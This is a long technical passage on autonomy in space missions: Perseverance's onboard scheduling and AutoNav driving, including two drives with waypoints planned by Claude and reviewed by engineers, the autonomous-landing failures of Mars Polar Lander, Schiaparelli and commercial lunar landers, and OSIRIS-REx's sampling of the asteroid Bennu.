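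The rerun shows how the planner reached a decision from its inputs. If a temperature sensor was wrong, the copy on Earth will repeat the mistake, and engineers need other telemetry to notice it. The rerun also covers only how schedules are made. Plan Controller's small shifts depend on conditions from one second to the next, so engineers presumably have to trace these shifts through the rover's ordinary event messages.

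### Where operators struggle

Heating causes the most trouble. If a mechanism is colder than predicted, it needs a longer warm-up, which delays the activity. An activity with a narrow start window may then miss that window, even though the rover could have done the work safely. The planning tool on Earth now looks for heated activities with less than 15 minutes of flexibility and adds an artificial activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. This makes the rover wake and begin heating early enough, but it uses some of the energy the planner was supposed to save.

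The planner also makes choices that experienced operators find strange. In nine cases out of ten it starts an activity as early as they have allowed, though they may expect it to group activities to save heat. Hazelrig and colleagues recommend teaching people to expect these early starts and having software on Earth choose better time limits. They also admit that the mission uses three different models of the rover's power and has not reconciled them. The rover can therefore behave in ways that the operators' own forecast seems to rule out.

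In the first months, the rover had to discard 20% of the energy it saved because its battery was already nearly full. The planner can also keep the computer on to stop the battery from charging past its limit, but this sometimes drains the battery more than discarding the surplus would have. Using the energy on the same sol avoids the problem, which is one reason for having optional activities.

By March 2025 the mission had filed 25 anomaly reports related to Simple Planner, out of 159 since the planner took over. The 25 include mistakes in the new tools and procedures on Earth. In the planner's first year, according to Gaines, five reports concerned flaws in its flight software, and two problems caused the rover to lose an activity. In one of these, operators activated a plan in an unusual way through an orbiter, and the software rejected the whole file.

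### How much more the rover does

By December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans over 700 sols and carried out more than 12,000 activities that scientists and engineers had requested. Chien (2026) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that it revised the schedule an average of 16 times a day. During this period it scheduled Perseverance's collection of a sample from the rock Cheyava Falls that may preserve signs of ancient life. People chose the rock and requested the sample.

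The clearest gains came on sols 942 and 947, when attempts to collect a sample failed. The planner switched the rover off after each failure and saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge, so the rover could try again the next day. With a fixed schedule, it would have stayed awake and spent the next sol recharging. Moffi and colleagues also credit the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in about its first year. Perseverance drove 13 kilometres under the planner up to January 2025, so this was an increase of roughly 6%.

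Some observations also improved. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for minerals and organic compounds, gives better results within a narrow temperature range. Fixed schedules often overheated it because operators allowed for a colder day than the rover had. The planner can start the heating later and take the measurement as soon as the instrument is ready.

In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity, paper finds* (2026) put the increase in science productivity at more than 10%. The figure depends on how productivity is measured, since counts of observations, working hours and metres driven could all give different results. An informal analysis by Chien (2025), in an earlier talk also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, counted activities over more than 300 sols from sol 1319 onwards. The rover completed 96%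 of the optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the number of other activities.

That count gives a short film of dust devils the same weight as a long measurement with the arm. The 96% also reflects more than the planner's skill. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that operators mark activities as optional partly to get around their own cautious power forecast, which does not count optional activities. These activities usually run because the rover had the energy all along, and a better forecast might have let the team put some of them in a fixed schedule.

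The planner has not made planning on Earth as fast as the mission had hoped. In early 2025, plans still took an average of 6.5 hours, compared with a goal of five, though single-sol plans took less than six.

Nearly all these results come from JPL, and often from people who built the planner. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, write that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. I find that easy to believe, given how much idle time fixed schedules produced. But comparing the years before and after October 2023 cannot isolate the planner's effect, because the rover also moved to new terrain, its generator weakened and its operators gained experience. Simulating the same sols with both methods would be a fairer test. The team did this on a small scale before the release by taking the plans from a fast drive on sols 385 to 410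 and calculating how far the rover would have travelled with the planner in control.

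## How Perseverance drives itself

The Onboard Planner determines when Perseverance's drives start, but not their route. Operators use orbital images to mark waypoints up to about 120 metres apart, and a program called AutoNav steers the rover from one to the next. When operators have recent images taken from the Martian surface, they usually plan up to the first 30 metres themselves, according to *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023).

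### From two pictures to the next metre

AutoNav moves the rover in steps of about a metre. *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) describes the cycle it repeats for each step. First, two cameras on the mast photograph the ground ahead. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two pictures, so the software can calculate its distance from that difference. It uses these distances to update a terrain map that stores the height of the ground at each point.

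The pictures also show how far the rover has moved. Wheels can spin in sand, so counting their turns may overestimate progress. Visual odometry finds the same features in successive pairs of pictures and calculates the rover's movement from them. If the wheels have turned far enough to travel a metre but the pictures show only 60 centimetres of progress, the slip is 40%.

The path planner, ENav, then considers about 1,700 possible paths, typically within six metres of the rover, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). It ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness, and checks the highest-ranked ones for safety. These checks take most of ENav's computing time, so it stops checking at a cut-off and picks the best path that has passed. It can therefore miss a better path further down the list, as *MLNav* (2022) points out.

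The rover's processor would take too long to calculate exactly how six wheels on a jointed suspension would settle on rough ground. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu and Ghosh, 2018) describes the shortcut Perseverance uses, called ACE. For each wheel, ACE draws a box around the area where the wheel might end up and finds the highest and lowest ground inside it. From these heights it calculates the worst possible tilt, the most extreme suspension angles and the smallest gap between the rover's belly and the ground.

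In a simplified example, the rover's belly is 60 centimetres above level ground and a 38-centimetre rock lies between the wheels. If the ground in all the boxes is level, the clearance is 22 centimetres. If every box contains a 5-centimetre dip, ACE calculates the clearance as if all the wheels had sunk into the dips, which leaves 17 centimetres. With a minimum clearance of 20 centimetres, ACE would accept the first path and reject the second, even if the wheels would have missed the dips. The boxes get larger further along a path, where the rover's position is less certain, and on slopes where it is likely to slip.

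This caution slows planning when few paths are safe, because ENav has to check many before one passes. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) tested two methods of moving promising paths up the list. In simulations, the methods greatly reduced the number of checks, and the rover reached its goal at least as often as without them. Each path still had to pass the ACE check.

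Earlier rovers stopped to process their pictures. Perseverance has a second processor for this work and plans its next step while driving the current one. A step takes about 24 seconds at the rover's top speed of 4.2 centimetres per second. Because the rover plans while driving, the newest pictures in its map date from two steps before the one it is planning. The software has to predict where the current step will end, so it checks the chosen move again just before making it.

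### Zones, limits and reasons to stop

AutoNav detects hazards only from the shape of the ground, so it can miss a flat sand trap. Operators therefore draw keep-out zones around possible sand traps and around things the rover should not drive over, such as sample tubes. Keep-in zones mark the area it must stay within. Engineers are trying to make the planner account for the ground's appearance as well. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes tests on Earth in which a trained model added hazards identified by their appearance to ENav's map, with the ACE check still in place.

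Operators draw the zones on orbital maps, but the rover estimates its position from its own movement, and the error grows as it drives. The software compensates by enlarging the keep-out zones and shrinking the keep-in zones. On sol 385, in March 2022, Perseverance had to pass between two craters with keep-out zones around their rims. It had driven 470 metres under that plan, and its position was so uncertain that the enlarged zones closed the gap. It stopped after 14 metres that day, as the operators had expected. They used new pictures to work out where it was, and the next day it drove 245 metres.

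Several other conditions also end a drive.

| Reason | What triggers the stop |
|---|---|
| No path | AutoNav finds no route that satisfies the safety limits and zones |
| Tilt | Sensors measure more than 25°; the software checks eight times a second |
| Slip | Slip exceeds the operators' limit: 60% until late 2024, up to 80% since |
| Visual odometry | The software repeatedly fails to match features between pictures |
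| Motors | A motor stalls or draws too much current, for example when a rock blocks a wheel |
| Time | The allotted time runs out; operators set it partly to keep the Sun out of the cameras' view |

An autonomous drive normally ends when the rover runs out of time. When AutoNav finds no path, it leaves the decision to people on Earth rather than trying a riskier path. The tilt and motor limits rely on direct measurements, so they can stop the rover even if its map is wrong.

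A 200-metre drive produces over 250 megabytes of images, too many to send to Earth. The rover usually sends every fifth pair of images and the last five pairs, and images from new drives eventually overwrite the rest. A map of the ground around the rover's final position normally arrives before the next planning shift, but details of why AutoNav preferred one path to another may arrive later. An analyst reviews the data that has arrived and decides whether the rover may continue driving.

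Sometimes the team extends the rover's route before seeing how its last drive ended. Over sols 407 to 409, in April 2022, planners kept adding waypoints, and the rover continued from wherever it had stopped, covering 700 metres.

### What the 75% and the 90% count

By sol 1265, in September 2024, Perseverance had driven 22.3 kilometres fully autonomously, about 75% of its total. Yet NASA often says more than 90% of its driving has been autonomous. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, explains the difference in its mileage table.

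| Way of driving | Metres | Share | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps the ground and steers around hazards | 22,332 | 75% | 75% and 90% |
| Maps the ground and stops at hazards | 180 | 1% | 90% |
| Follows a path set by people, with mapping on | 4,554 | 15% | 90% |
| Follows a path set by people, with visual odometry only | 2,405 | 8% | neither |
| Follows a path set by people, without using pictures | 316 | 1% | neither |

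The third row accounts for nearly all of the difference. In this mode the rover builds a terrain map but does not steer by it, so it would not avoid a rock that the map showed. The 90% figure is a fair measure of how often the mapping software ran, but 75% better measures how often the rover chose its own path. The 75% share had hardly changed by December 2025, when the fully autonomous distance reached 31.9 kilometres.

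IEEE Spectrum compares Perseverance's 90% with 6.2% for Curiosity. The 75% figure is probably fairer to compare, since Rankin and colleagues count only AutoNav drives and also put the earlier rovers' share below 7%. Even at 75%, Perseverance's share is about twelve times Curiosity's.

Better software explains only part of the gap. Curiosity's operators lose most of its speed when they use both visual odometry and hazard avoidance, which together slow it from about 103 metres an hour to 11. Its AutoNav also didn't avoid the small, sharp rocks that were making holes in its wheels, an engineer says in NASA JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*. Perseverance averages 92 metres an hour in full autonomy, slightly more than on paths that people have planned.

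Operators also choose routes that suit AutoNav. In spring 2022 they sent the rover 4.8 kilometres around a field of sand ripples instead of 2.4 kilometres through it, partly because they expected AutoNav to struggle in the ripples. Perseverance drove 5.06 kilometres in 31 sols, 94.8% of it autonomously. A high autonomous share therefore shows that people and software worked well together, but it is weaker evidence of how AutoNav would cope with ground that nobody had selected for it.

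On October 11, 2026, its 2,006th sol, Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world. Engineers had designed it to travel 20 kilometres. A 91-metre drive brought its total to 45.22 kilometres, compared with 45.16 kilometres for Opportunity, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Opportunity operated for almost 15 years.

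### Changing the limits on the crater rim

Perseverance landed with AutoNav set to reject any path that might tilt it more than 16°. The engineers had based this limit on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. The limit worked well for three years on the fairly flat floor of Jezero crater. In March 2024 the rover reached rockier, steeper ground where AutoNav could not find a path. For two months people planned the drives, which averaged 43 metres a sol, compared with 130 for AutoNav drives.

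In April the team raised the planning limit on tilt to 20°. It also reduced the required gap under the belly from 25 centimetres to 20, after confirming that the rover did not need the extra margin. In August the first two drives up the crater rim stopped early because the rover found no path. The team ran thousands of simulations and then raised the planning limit again, to 24°. The separate tilt limit at which a moving rover stops stayed at 25°.

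The margin between the two tilt limits shrank from nine degrees to one. Verma and colleagues write that the changes did not increase the risk to the rover. This is plausible, because ACE already uses the worst tilt the map allows, so the rover should usually tilt less than its plan permits. But if the map is wrong or a wheel slides, the rover now has less margin before it has to stop.

Slip then became the main problem and ended four of five drives early between sols 1251 and 1264. AutoNav predicts slip from a table of expected slip at each slope angle. The team loaded several tables for different kinds of ground, so it could raise the slip limit to 80% on loose ground. A table with higher expected slip also makes ACE's wheel boxes larger, so the rover accepts more slip but becomes more cautious around rocks. This suits steep, sandy slopes with few obstacles.

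Even with the new limits, slip stopped many drives in autumn 2024 as the rover climbed a slope called Summerland Trail, Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge*. Planners had expected the slope to be easy because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. Operators had to send the rover across the slope and sometimes backwards to reach firmer ground. At another site, slip exceeded 94% on slopes of about 20°, and the scientists chose to go elsewhere.

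Near the top, the ground was so featureless that visual odometry repeatedly failed and ended two drives. For the third drive, operators switched off the usual response to these failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The rover is designed to free itself even after its wheels have turned 20 metres without moving it forward, and the ground there was firm. The operators relaxed this protection for one known stretch of ground, which seems safer than relaxing it for every drive.

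The team was stricter with new software. An August 2025 update included changes to AutoNav, but engineers could not test everything in time because they had removed motors from the test rover on Earth for durability tests. They kept the untested new features switched off on Mars.

In February 2026 Perseverance determined its position without help for the first time, by comparing its pictures with an orbital map. A successful match resets the growing uncertainty about the rover's position, which had closed the gap on sol 385. The calculation runs on a processor installed to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. Some of the processor's memory is faulty, so the rover accepts a position only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On the first attempt one run failed, but the next two gave identical results.

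### Two drives with waypoints from Claude

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Claude ran on Earth rather than on the rover. It studied orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude assembled the route from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's planning language.

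Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables. NASA JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's expected positions and checked for hazards along the route.

The engineers made only minor changes. In the one example Anthropic gives, they divided the route through a narrow corridor more finely after ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly.

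During the drives, AutoNav still mapped the ground, compared possible paths and steered around obstacles between the waypoints. A replay of the second drive shows the paths it compared. Claude had taken over part of the route planners' job, but the rover was allowed to make the same decisions on its own as before.

The drives show that Claude could produce a usable route from orbital data. They are weaker evidence that its routes are as good as people's, because engineers corrected the plan and AutoNav could avoid rocks the plan had missed. Anthropic reports that engineers expect this method to halve route-planning time. Testing that would require people and Claude to plan many of the same drives separately.

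### A faster rover in the desert

In March 2026 JPL tested ERNEST, a four-wheeled prototype rover 1.2 metres long, in the Colorado Desert of southern California. It covered 26 kilometres in 37 hours of driving over seven days, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026). Its average speed was about 700 metres an hour, more than seven times Perseverance's autonomous speed. The team also drove it at night and in low sunlight to imitate the long shadows near the Moon's poles.

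The test showed that a small rover can navigate long distances at much higher speeds, at least on Earth. Engineers followed it and occasionally intervened, which nobody could do on Mars, and the announcement gives no figure for how often they did. ERNEST also learned to lift its wheels over obstacles through trial and error in simulation, and has since done this on obstacle courses at JPL. The team is now starting to combine this skill with long-distance navigation, so that the rover can decide for itself whether to climb over an obstacle or go around it.

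## Landing on Mars and the Moon without override

When AutoNav finds no safe path, Perseverance stops and waits for instructions, but a lander cannot stop during its descent. It reaches the ground about seven minutes after entering the atmosphere of Mars, whatever happens on the way. Safe mode cannot protect it during those minutes, and a craft hanging from a parachute cannot abort its approach and back away, as an asteroid probe can.

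On February 18, 2021, the day Perseverance landed, a radio signal took 11 minutes 22 seconds to reach Earth. When controllers saw the first sign that the craft had entered the atmosphere, the rover had already been on the ground for about four minutes. A command sent at that moment would have arrived more than 15 minutes after the landing. Even when Mars is closest and a signal takes only three minutes, the round trip takes six of the descent's seven minutes. Controllers could then respond only to events in the first minute, long before the parachute opens.

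### How Perseverance chose its landing spot

Much of the landing area in Jezero crater was dangerous. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* lists cliffs, rocks and dune fields that the rover could not have driven out of. Earlier missions would have avoided such a site.

Perseverance's software first had to determine when to open the parachute. Earlier landers opened theirs after slowing to a set speed. Perseverance also used its distance to the target, a method called a range trigger. It opened the parachute early if it was going to overshoot and later if it was going to fall short. The planned opening speed was about 420 metres per second, so each second of delay carried the craft up to 420 metres further. The parachute still had to open within the range of speeds it could withstand.

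The craft next had to find its position. Estimates made before entry were off by one or two kilometres, and the error grew to two or three during entry, according to a NASA explanation quoted in Futurism's *First person vid shows Perseverance hurtling toward Martian surface*. That error is too large for a lander to steer clear of a particular cliff. Perseverance therefore used terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander finds its position by comparing pictures of the ground with a stored map.

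After the heat shield fell away, a downward-pointing camera began photographing the crater. The software adjusted each picture for the craft's height and tilt so that it resembled the map, then searched for small patches of ground that appeared in both. It first matched a few patches over a wide area to find the craft's rough position, then matched many more in finer detail. Motion sensors tracked the craft's movement between pictures. NASA expected an accuracy of about 40 metres.

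A second program, Safe Target Selection, then picked the landing spot. Engineers had already marked hazards on the map using pictures from orbit, and the program chose the safest spot the craft could still reach. It did not check the descent pictures for new hazards, so a rock too small to see from orbit could not affect the choice.

About two kilometres up, the craft dropped its parachute and flew to the chosen spot on rocket engines. Near the ground, it lowered the rover on cables, released it after touchdown and flew away to crash at a safe distance.

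The craft had to land within 60 metres of the selected target. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* explains that engineers divided this allowance among errors in choosing the target, estimating the craft's position, and steering. The rover touched down about five metres from the target. This excellent result comes from a single landing and measures only how precisely the craft reached its target, not how safe the target was, which depended on the engineers' map.

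The engineers also limited what the new system could do. JPL slides (2021) describe a simple interface that "does no harm" to the landing software inherited from the Curiosity rover. If the map matching had failed, the craft could still have landed, but it could not have steered around the mapped hazards.

### Mars Polar Lander and the signal from its legs

Mars Polar Lander was lost on arrival at Mars on December 3, 1999. Its last signal came before it entered the atmosphere, as the space reporter Harwood noted, so investigators had no data from the descent. A JPL review board had to work from the design and ground tests. It considered several failures plausible, including rough terrain and a loss of control, but found compelling evidence for only one: the engines had probably shut down too early. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* stresses that no flight data confirm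 this.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The legs stayed folded until late in the descent, and when they sprang open, the jolt could briefly trigger a sensor. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown if two consecutive readings from the same leg were positive. It was supposed to ignore readings from before the lander was 40 metres above the ground, but it kept a touchdown it had recorded earlier, so it would have switched off the engines as soon as it began acting on the sensors at 40 metres.

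At that point, the lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity at 3.7 metres per second squared, its speed at the ground would have been

v = √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second,

which matches the figure in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. The planned touchdown speed was 2.4 metres per second.

The software would therefore have treated the lander as being on the ground while its own altitude estimate was 40 metres. Comparing the touchdown signal with that estimate would have exposed the error. Clearing the old signal before switching on the touchdown check, which takes about one line of code, would have prevented it. Perseverance's descent stage had no leg sensors and instead detected touchdown from the drop in thrust once the ground was carrying the rover's weight.

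The engineers knew about the false signals. According to Dr. Dobb's, they had required the software to ignore them, but the requirement did not describe the signals, and the programmers didn't properly allow for them. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that no test plan included a check that the software could withstand brief false signals.

A test of the lander's leg deployment before launch might still have revealed the problem, but engineers had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, so the test could not show what the software would do. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the full test. SpaceRef reported that the false signals appeared in tests in 2000, after the lander was lost. An official told Harwood that this problem would have caused the loss even if everything else had worked perfectly.

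The project deliberately omitted the telemetry to economize. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) treats the omission as defensible for a single project but not for the wider Mars programme, because the designers of later landers needed to know what had gone wrong.

### Schiaparelli and the altitude below zero

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars before a larger mission. Throughout its descent on October 19, 2016, it sent telemetry to the orbiter that had carried it to Mars, so investigators could reconstruct the failure almost second by second. The times below come from the inquiry report, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*.

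| Time (UTC) | What happened to the lander | What the software calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute opens and the lander swings | The lander has turned almost upside down |
| 14:46:19 | The radar starts and correctly measures distance | The altitude is negative |
| 14:46:46 | Descent continues normally | The time limit for agreement has passed, so the radar data must be used |
| 14:46:49 | The parachute and back shell separate | The lander is low enough to release them |
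| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start | The final descent has begun |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop at about 3.7 km | The lander has almost reached the ground |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 m/s | The lander is already on the surface |

The trouble began with the inertial measurement unit, which measures how fast a craft is turning. The software tracked the lander's orientation by multiplying each reading by the time it covered and adding up the results. As the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the unit could measure, and the unit raised a "saturation" flag. While the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning at the maximum measurable rate, although it was actually swinging back and forth.

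The flag stayed set for about a second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). That produced an error of about 165 degrees. The engineers had expected the flag to last only 15 milliseconds. At the same rate, that would have produced an error of about 2.5 degrees, and Tolker-Nielsen writes that the landing would probably have succeeded.

The swinging soon died down, but the wrong orientation remained in the software. When the radar measured a distance r to the ground, the software converted it to an altitude h using the angle θ between the beam and the vertical:

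h = r cos θ

With a distance of 4 kilometres and an angle of 165 degrees, the result is about −3.9 kilometres. The software released the parachute because this altitude was below the release limit. It then decided when to stop the thrusters by estimating the lander's energy from its altitude and speed. In simplified form, the energy per kilogram is

E = gh + v²/2

At an altitude of −3.6 kilometres, the first term is about −13,000 joules. Even at 150 metres per second, the speed at which the lander later hit the ground, the second term is only about 11,000. The total was below the shutdown threshold, so the thrusters ran for three seconds instead of about 30. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the lander switched on its surface instruments as it fell and sent one packet of data from them.

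The software's cross-check detected that the radar and the motion data disagreed. But the designers had considered only a radar fault, not the possibility that the radar was right and the orientation estimate was wrong. Since landing without radar was impossible, they had instructed the software to use the radar anyway if the disagreement lasted too long. This rule was defensible for a radar that gave a few bad readings.

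Simple checks could have revealed this. An altitude above solid ground cannot be negative, and a lander cannot drop from several kilometres to below the surface in a second. If the lander had really been upside down, its radar would have pointed at the sky and received no echoes from the ground. The inquiry board thought a landing might still have been possible, because the software could have used the radar to work out which way was up. The lander would also have needed a backup way to land, which nobody had designed.

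Engineers missed the fault in testing for several reasons. Their parachute simulation left out the rapid changes in open area that make a lander swing when it is travelling at supersonic speed. At least one simulated landing still showed rotation above 150 degrees per second, but they did not study the worst case around it. On the test bench, they could not feed realistic motion into the measurement unit. When they accepted the unit from its supplier, they did not measure how long its saturation flag lasted, and they did not test saturation afterwards. The software also had the wrong sign for rotation during saturation, but this made no difference because a large error in either direction would have caused the crash.

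ESA had cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop test, but the board concluded that it would not have helped because it was subsonic. The project had replaced duplicate electronics with a single set to save money, and missing the launch window would have meant a 26-month wait. Tolker-Nielsen links these budget and schedule pressures to shortcuts in the fault protection.

### Why 2.6 seconds is still too long

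The 2.6-second round trip to the Moon is usually too long for operators to rescue a lander, as the crash of Resilience, built by the Japanese company ispace, illustrates. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reported that the lander's telemetry stopped on June 6, 2025 (Japanese time), when it was 193 metres above the surface and descending at 42 metres per second.

By the time that last reading reached Earth, the lander would have been at about 138 metres. A command sent immediately would have reached it at about 84 metres, two seconds before impact. To stop in that distance, the engines would have had to slow it by more than 10 metres per second every second while also counteracting lunar gravity. An operator would also have needed time to read the display, understand the problem and send the right command.

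Operators would have had to act much earlier, but they were missing the same information as the lander. Its laser range finder gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile up, according to *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder* (Sookdeo, 2025). Before then, operators could have seen that the reading was missing, but they could not have known the correct altitude.

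ispace (2025) attributed the crash to the range finder's hardware and ruled out the guidance software and the engines. The device had probably deteriorated in flight or performed worse than expected from the start. *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports that the company had narrowed the exact fault to four possibilities. An outside task force later took a broader view. Its seven recommendations, summarised in ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026), include terrain-relative navigation, more testing and better fault detection. These would make a landing less dependent on one sensor, which seems more useful than simply buying a better range finder.

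The company's first lander had crashed in April 2023 for nearly the opposite reason. As it passed over the rim of a crater, the ground dropped by about three kilometres and the measured altitude rose sharply. According to ispace, the software filtered out readings too far from its own estimate, so it treated the correct altitude as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. The lander slowed almost to a standstill about five kilometres up, where its estimated altitude was zero, and fell when its fuel ran out. Schiaparelli's software had accepted a correct radar reading but combined it with an incorrect orientation estimate. In both cases, the software detected a disagreement but attributed it to the wrong source.

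Athena, a lander built by the US company Intuitive Machines, came down near the lunar south pole on March 6, 2025, and ended up on its side. In Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025), chief executive Steve Altemus gives three causes. The laser altimeter's signal was noisy and distorted, low sunlight cast long shadows across rough ground, and the navigation software based its crater recognition on pictures taken from 100 kilometres up, which did not show how the craters would look from lower down in that light.

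Athena's map matching was similar in principle to Perseverance's, but the conditions were harder. Perseverance landed in mid-afternoon, about when the orbiter that supplied its map takes pictures, so the shadows were probably similar to those on the map. For its next lander, Intuitive Machines has added altimeters of different types, because two identical ones may fail in the same way. It has also added a speed sensor that doesn't depend on light and a larger crater database. *IM-2’s Imperfect Landing Due to Altimeter Interference, South Pole Lighting Conditions* (2025) reports that an altimeter problem also contributed to the fall of the company's previous lander in 2024.

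Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost landed upright on Mare Crisium, a volcanic plain, four days before Athena landed. It operated for 346 hours of lunar daylight, according to Space Daily's *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025 either crashed* (2026). Its success shows that a commercial lander can land safely without override, though the same system might not have coped at the south pole, where the light and terrain are much worse.

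The landings planned for 2026 would have provided more evidence, but they were delayed. In late October, Foust (2026) reported in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* that none of the four American landers due that year had launched and that China had postponed its Chang'e-7 mission until at least 2027.

Operators could perhaps play a limited role in a Moon landing if the lander hovered while they approved a landing spot. Hovering through a ten-second decision and the 2.6-second delay would use as much fuel as a speed change of about 20 metres per second, compared with roughly 1,700 to slow down from lunar orbit. The ispace task force recommended using spare fuel to reduce landing risk. But hovering requires a reliable altitude measurement, which Resilience didn't have, and a working link at the most critical moment. The software would still have to decide if the link failed.

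### Decisions made before the descent

Because engineers cannot correct a landing while it is happening, they set the rules beforehand, including the speed limits for the parachute, the altitude for each step and the response when two sensors disagree. They can still send corrections while the craft is approaching Mars, but the rules are fixed by the time it enters the atmosphere. The craft then follows even a bad rule exactly as written, as Schiaparelli did.

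Engineers test the rules mainly in Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a landing many times with random changes in wind, sensor errors and other conditions. NASA says the team behind Perseverance's navigation system simulated thousands of landings. If 3,000 simulated landings all succeed, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would fail, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But that confidence applies only to the simulated lander. The Schiaparelli team also used Monte Carlo simulations, and more runs with the same parachute model would have repeated its error. When JPL ran its own, more detailed model after the crash, many simulated landings saturated the sensor.

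Landers can also fail because their developers simulate the wrong terrain. The company ispace changed the landing site of its 2023 mission late in development and did not adequately simulate the ground along the new route.

Tolker-Nielsen therefore recommends deliberately combining the worst conditions as well as drawing conditions at random. Tests with real hardware can also expose errors in a model. JPL's *A Neil Armstrong for Mars* (2019) describes a test of Perseverance's vision system on a helicopter over Death Valley. JPL had flown an earlier version on a small rocket in 2014, and JPL's *Tricky terrain helping to assure a safe rover landing* reports that the rocket changed course by itself to avoid hazards. Neither test could reproduce a supersonic descent on Mars, so engineers had to test the parts separately and rely on simulations to combine them.

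A successful landing can leave flaws undiscovered. Tolker-Nielsen notes that if Schiaparelli's saturation flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, engineers would probably never have found the weak parachute model or the poor fault checks. Engineers should therefore examine the data from a good landing as carefully as the data from a crash, looking for sensors that came close to their limits and checks that nearly failed.

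Descent telemetry arrives too late for a rescue, so its main use is in working out what went wrong after a failure. Schiaparelli sent 8 kilobits per second, for a total of about 300 kilobytes between entry and impact. It stored more detailed data on board to send after landing, and those data were lost in the crash. The inquiry board recommended choosing the live measurements separately for each phase of the descent and considering sending stored data on the way down.

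## Touching an asteroid without override

A craft descending to Mars has to land or crash, but one approaching a small asteroid can turn back, because the asteroid's gravity is so weak. NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe spent more than two years at Bennu, a heap of rubble about 490 metres across. Moreau, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities for Greater Autonomy for OSIRIS-APEX Spacecraft Operations at Apophis*, put the probe's speed at about 5 centimetres per second when it orbited 2 kilometres from Bennu's centre. The escape speed at the surface, which is enough to leave for good, follows from that figure:

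v(escape) = v(orbit) × √(2r / R) ≈ 5 × √(2 × 2,000 / 245) ≈ 20 centimetres per second

Here r is the radius of the orbit and R is the radius of Bennu, both in metres. A stone dropped from five metres above Bennu would take about six minutes to land.

OSIRIS-REx was to touch the asteroid's surface at 10 centimetres per second, collect a sample within seconds and leave with a burn of 70 centimetres per second, all without landing. If something went wrong on the way down, the probe could make the same burn early. It could attempt to collect a sample up to three times.

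Weak gravity also made safe mode dangerous. Entering it could change the probe's speed by 1 or 2 centimetres per second, enough in the worst case to send the probe into Bennu within 12 hours. Controllers might have needed 24 hours or more to find out whether it was on a collision course. They therefore programmed the probe to make a burn towards the Sun if it entered safe mode, so that it would drift away from Bennu.

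The sampling took place on October 20, 2020, when Bennu was 320 million kilometres from Earth, according to the project manager, quoted in We Report Space's *Sampling Success* (2020). Signals took about 18 minutes to travel each way, and the final approach took 22 minutes, so controllers could not have responded in time to anything that happened during it.

### Why pictures replaced the laser

Before launch, scientists observed from Earth how quickly Bennu's surface warms and cools, and inferred that much of it was as fine as beach sand. Engineers designed the probe to touch down within 25 metres of its target. During the descent, the probe was to measure its height twice with a lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, and use the measurements to adjust its burns.

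When OSIRIS-REx arrived at Bennu in late 2018, it found boulders everywhere, some as large as buildings. *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, by Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, reports that the largest hazard-free areas were no more than 8 metres in radius. *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (2025), a retrospective by project manager Burns and chief scientist Lauretta, puts the radius at only 4 metres.

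The lidar could not guide the probe to such a small area. It measured distance but not sideways position, and its readings would have jumped as the probe flew over boulders, making the corrections unpredictable.

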